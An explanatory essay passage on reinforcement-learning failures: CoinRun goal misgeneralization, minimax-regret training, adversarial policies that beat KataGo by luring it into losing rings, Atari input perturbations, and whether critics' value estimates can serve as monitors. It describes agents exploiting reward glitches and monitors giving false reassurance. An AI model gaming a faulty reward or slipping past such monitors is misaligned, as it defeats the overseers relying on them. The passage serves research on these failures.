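The actor and critic can disagree because the finished actor doesn't consult the critic. In every training level, moving right was a good strategy until the run ended at the coin. No training run included the space beyond the wall, so nothing had corrected the actor or the critic there. The result is good evidence that a critic's output can be a poor predictor of what the agent will do in a new setting. It is weaker evidence that the actor has a goal of its own, since a habit of pressing "right" while avoiding obstacles would produce the same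 behavior.

A reader of early interpretability experiments on this agent pointed out that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered test levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some grey squares in the top-left corner. The test images therefore differed from the training images more than the researchers had realised, which may have made the network respond less to coins. The 2022 paper describes agents trained on Procgen levels, which would remove this mismatch. But in either version, the critic had never seen an end wall without a coin beside it, so it could not have learned that such a wall is worthless.

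Other games gave similar results, though the researchers examined the critic only in CoinRun. In one maze game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys always led to reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, which only delayed the reward.

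### More varied training

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained with no randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it apparently had a little influence on the actor.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had tried shares between zero and 2%, and explain why very small ones might fail. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner of a maze misses the cheese in 1% of training levels. Ignoring the cheese then lowers its average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the mouse still ignoring the cheese, and it will do badly wherever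 the cheese is usually not in the corner.

Their remedy is to train against the worst case. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is the return it misses there:

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ.

An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. An ideal agent that sees the whole level has zero regret in every level, so an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum falls short of the best possible return by at most ε in any level. It therefore cannot misgeneralize badly on any mix of those levels.

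Real adversaries have to find the revealing levels and estimate the regret. The researchers tested several adversaries in three maze games, with revealing levels making up 0.001% to 10% of the levels supplied. Ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels in two games and 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that. When a program supplied the best possible return, the most flexible adversary worked at every share tested in all three games. When there were no revealing levels, it worked only if it could create them by editing other levels.

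Without that program, the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as its estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, this method did worse than ordinary training. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1, the estimated regret is 0, so the adversary skips the level even though it is the kind the agent most needs.

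These results show what returns the agents earned, but they don't establish that the critics had stopped assigning the corner a high value. This matters to anyone who wants to use the critic as a monitor.

### A confident Go program

An opponent can deliberately search for such errors. KataGo is an open-source Go program that, like Leela, combines a value head with search and learns by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat it.

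The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules in use. The researchers blocked that strategy and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing as was used to train KataGo.

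The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 rounds of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still lost to amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo without learning much about Go.

For most of a typical losing game, KataGo was over 99% confident that it would win. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, and in some games it swung wildly first. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. By contrast, the false detections in ordinary CoinRun levels lasted a single step.

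A standard penalty for a forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.69 for a forecast that gave each side 50%, and 4.6 for one that gave 99% to a win when the game was lost. In the games that KataGo lost, its average penalty stayed well above normal until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

The confidence may also have made the ring harder to save. If nearly every move has an estimated 99% chance of winning, the estimates do little to steer the search toward the one move that prevents the capture.

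The researchers compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed a ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels diverged sharply in layer 26. This suggests that the misjudgment arises around layer 26, but doesn't explain how the network comes to evaluate a ring as safe.

### How far search and retraining helped

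KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched further, but still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million rounds of search per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The search averages the value head's estimates for the positions it reaches. If the value head makes the same error on nearly all of them, the average is wrong too, until the search reaches the capture itself.

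Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but researchers could beat the new networks again by training the attacker further against them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports this result for several defences. Every row of the table after the 2022 network uses a newly trained or retrained attacker.

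| Program under attack | Rounds of search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
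| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the 2024 tests. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the figures don't rank the defences precisely, but they do show that every defence failed. Some attackers also needed little computing. One used less than 5% as much as the defended variant and won 81% of games at 512 rounds of search, though only 4% at 4,096.

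Rings differ in size, position and contents. A person who understands one can handle the others, but KataGo's training on some kinds didn't carry over smoothly to the rest. An attacker has no reason to look beyond the first kind that still works, so each round of defence covers only a few. Tseng and colleagues also found a quite different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

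KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness arose because convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now think that self-play training is a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would correct the error.

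No network in these tests is newer than May 2024. The KataGo project has since listed stronger ones, the latest from April 2026, but it rates them by games against other KataGo networks, which would not expose a weakness they share. In August 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Ke Jie, a Go champion who had lost to AlphaGo, said the strongest programs can still be beaten by pretending to play like a fool. Ke described messy moves that the program follows into a lost position, even with a head start of nine stones. His livestream remarks are weak evidence about any particular network, but they fit the earlier results, in which a Go expert on Wang's team also beat KataGo after giving it nine stones.

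### Small changes to the input

Go opponents can only place stones. Other attacks alter an agent's input directly, for example by changing the pixels on a screen too slightly for a person to notice. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how sensitive Atari agents trained with Double DQN are to such changes. For a screen s, the method looks for the small change that makes this gap as large as possible:

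Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, a),

where s′ is the changed screen, a is the action with the highest value on the original screen, and a′ is the action with the highest value on the changed one. The gap is zero if the agent still prefers the same action. In the corridor, a change that raised the value of waiting at A from 0.729 to 0.829 would create a gap of about 0.02, and the agent would wait.

Some of the sensitivity persisted from screen to screen. In Freeway, the most sensitive direction from one set of games captured 99% as much of the sensitivity in a second set as the second set's own most sensitive direction. In Pong, it captured 49% as much. Agents trained to withstand small changes still had sensitive directions, but these directions had less in common with one another than in ordinary agents, and the sensitivity varied much more over time.

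Sensitivity can be correct, because a ball a few pixels higher in Pong may require a different action. The measure also doesn't detect a change that raises every action's value equally. So the study is better evidence about unstable choices than about how far a small change can move a predicted value away from the true return.

Wang and colleagues cite work in which adding two moves to the game record made the Go program KataGo play badly with fewer than 50 rounds of search, while its estimated chance of winning with 800 rounds hardly changed. They consider the attack unrealistic because, in the altered record, KataGo itself had just chosen an odd move.

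### When the reward is wrong

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward by how much reward the agent earns. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned little, which showed that something was wrong, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward earns a lot. The critic learns to predict the reward it receives, even if the designers wrote a bad rule, a sensor broke or somebody tampered with the record.

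If the recorder in the corridor breaks after training, when B's value is 0.9, the first wait in B gives a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.91. This error is useful evidence of a fault, but it shrinks as the critic keeps learning and is zero again once B's value has risen to 10. A critic that has stopped learning would keep underestimating the recorded reward, so its TD error would remain as evidence that something had changed.

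Training against worst-case regret doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that reveal a wrong goal, but acknowledge that it may be misspecified in such levels. Suppose a glitch in one level lets an agent collect 10 points, while playing properly earns 1. An agent that plays properly then has a regret of 9, so an ideal adversary would keep presenting that level until the agent learned to use the glitch.

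### Does a false value warn an observer?

KataGo's estimate would have reassured an observer for most of the game during an attack. In CoinRun, the critic's output was highest beside an empty wall. Errors like these give false reassurance when a warning would be most useful. A critic can also produce a false alarm, but people will usually investigate an alarm, while a predicted 99% chance of winning gives them no similar reason to check.

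Checking the critic's average accuracy beforehand would not help much. Suppose that when KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning, it wins 99% of ordinary games, but one game in 1,000 is against an attacker and it loses. Its observed win rate falls to 98.9%, a drop few people would notice.

TD errors can be almost as uninformative. Suppose a CoinRun critic assigns a value of 9 to standing at the empty wall, and the agent stays there. No reward comes, but the next state looks the same and also gets 9. With γ = 0.999, the TD error at each step is 0.999 × 9 − 9 = −0.009. Because a value doesn't specify when reward should arrive, the prediction can remain false for a long time without producing a large TD error at any step. Recording the estimate and comparing it with the reward collected over the next few hundred steps is a better test.

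When the agent could walk through the wall, it kept going even as the critic's value fell. An observer could treat such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. But the mismatch appeared only because the actor and critic had learned different cues. If both had learned to head for the wall, the agent would have stopped there with a high value, and the observer would have seen no mismatch.

Comparing several programs has a similar weakness. The attacker trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs far stronger than it. People have used rings to beat these and other programs much more reliably. Agreement among programs trained by self-play is therefore weak evidence that a position is safe. A sharp difference between KataGo's quick estimate and one from a long search would be a better warning, although the long search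 can be wrong too.

None of these comparisons would reveal the broken recorder in the corridor, because the value, the TD errors and the recorded returns would all match. To find the fault, someone would have to count how often the agent actually comes out of the exit.
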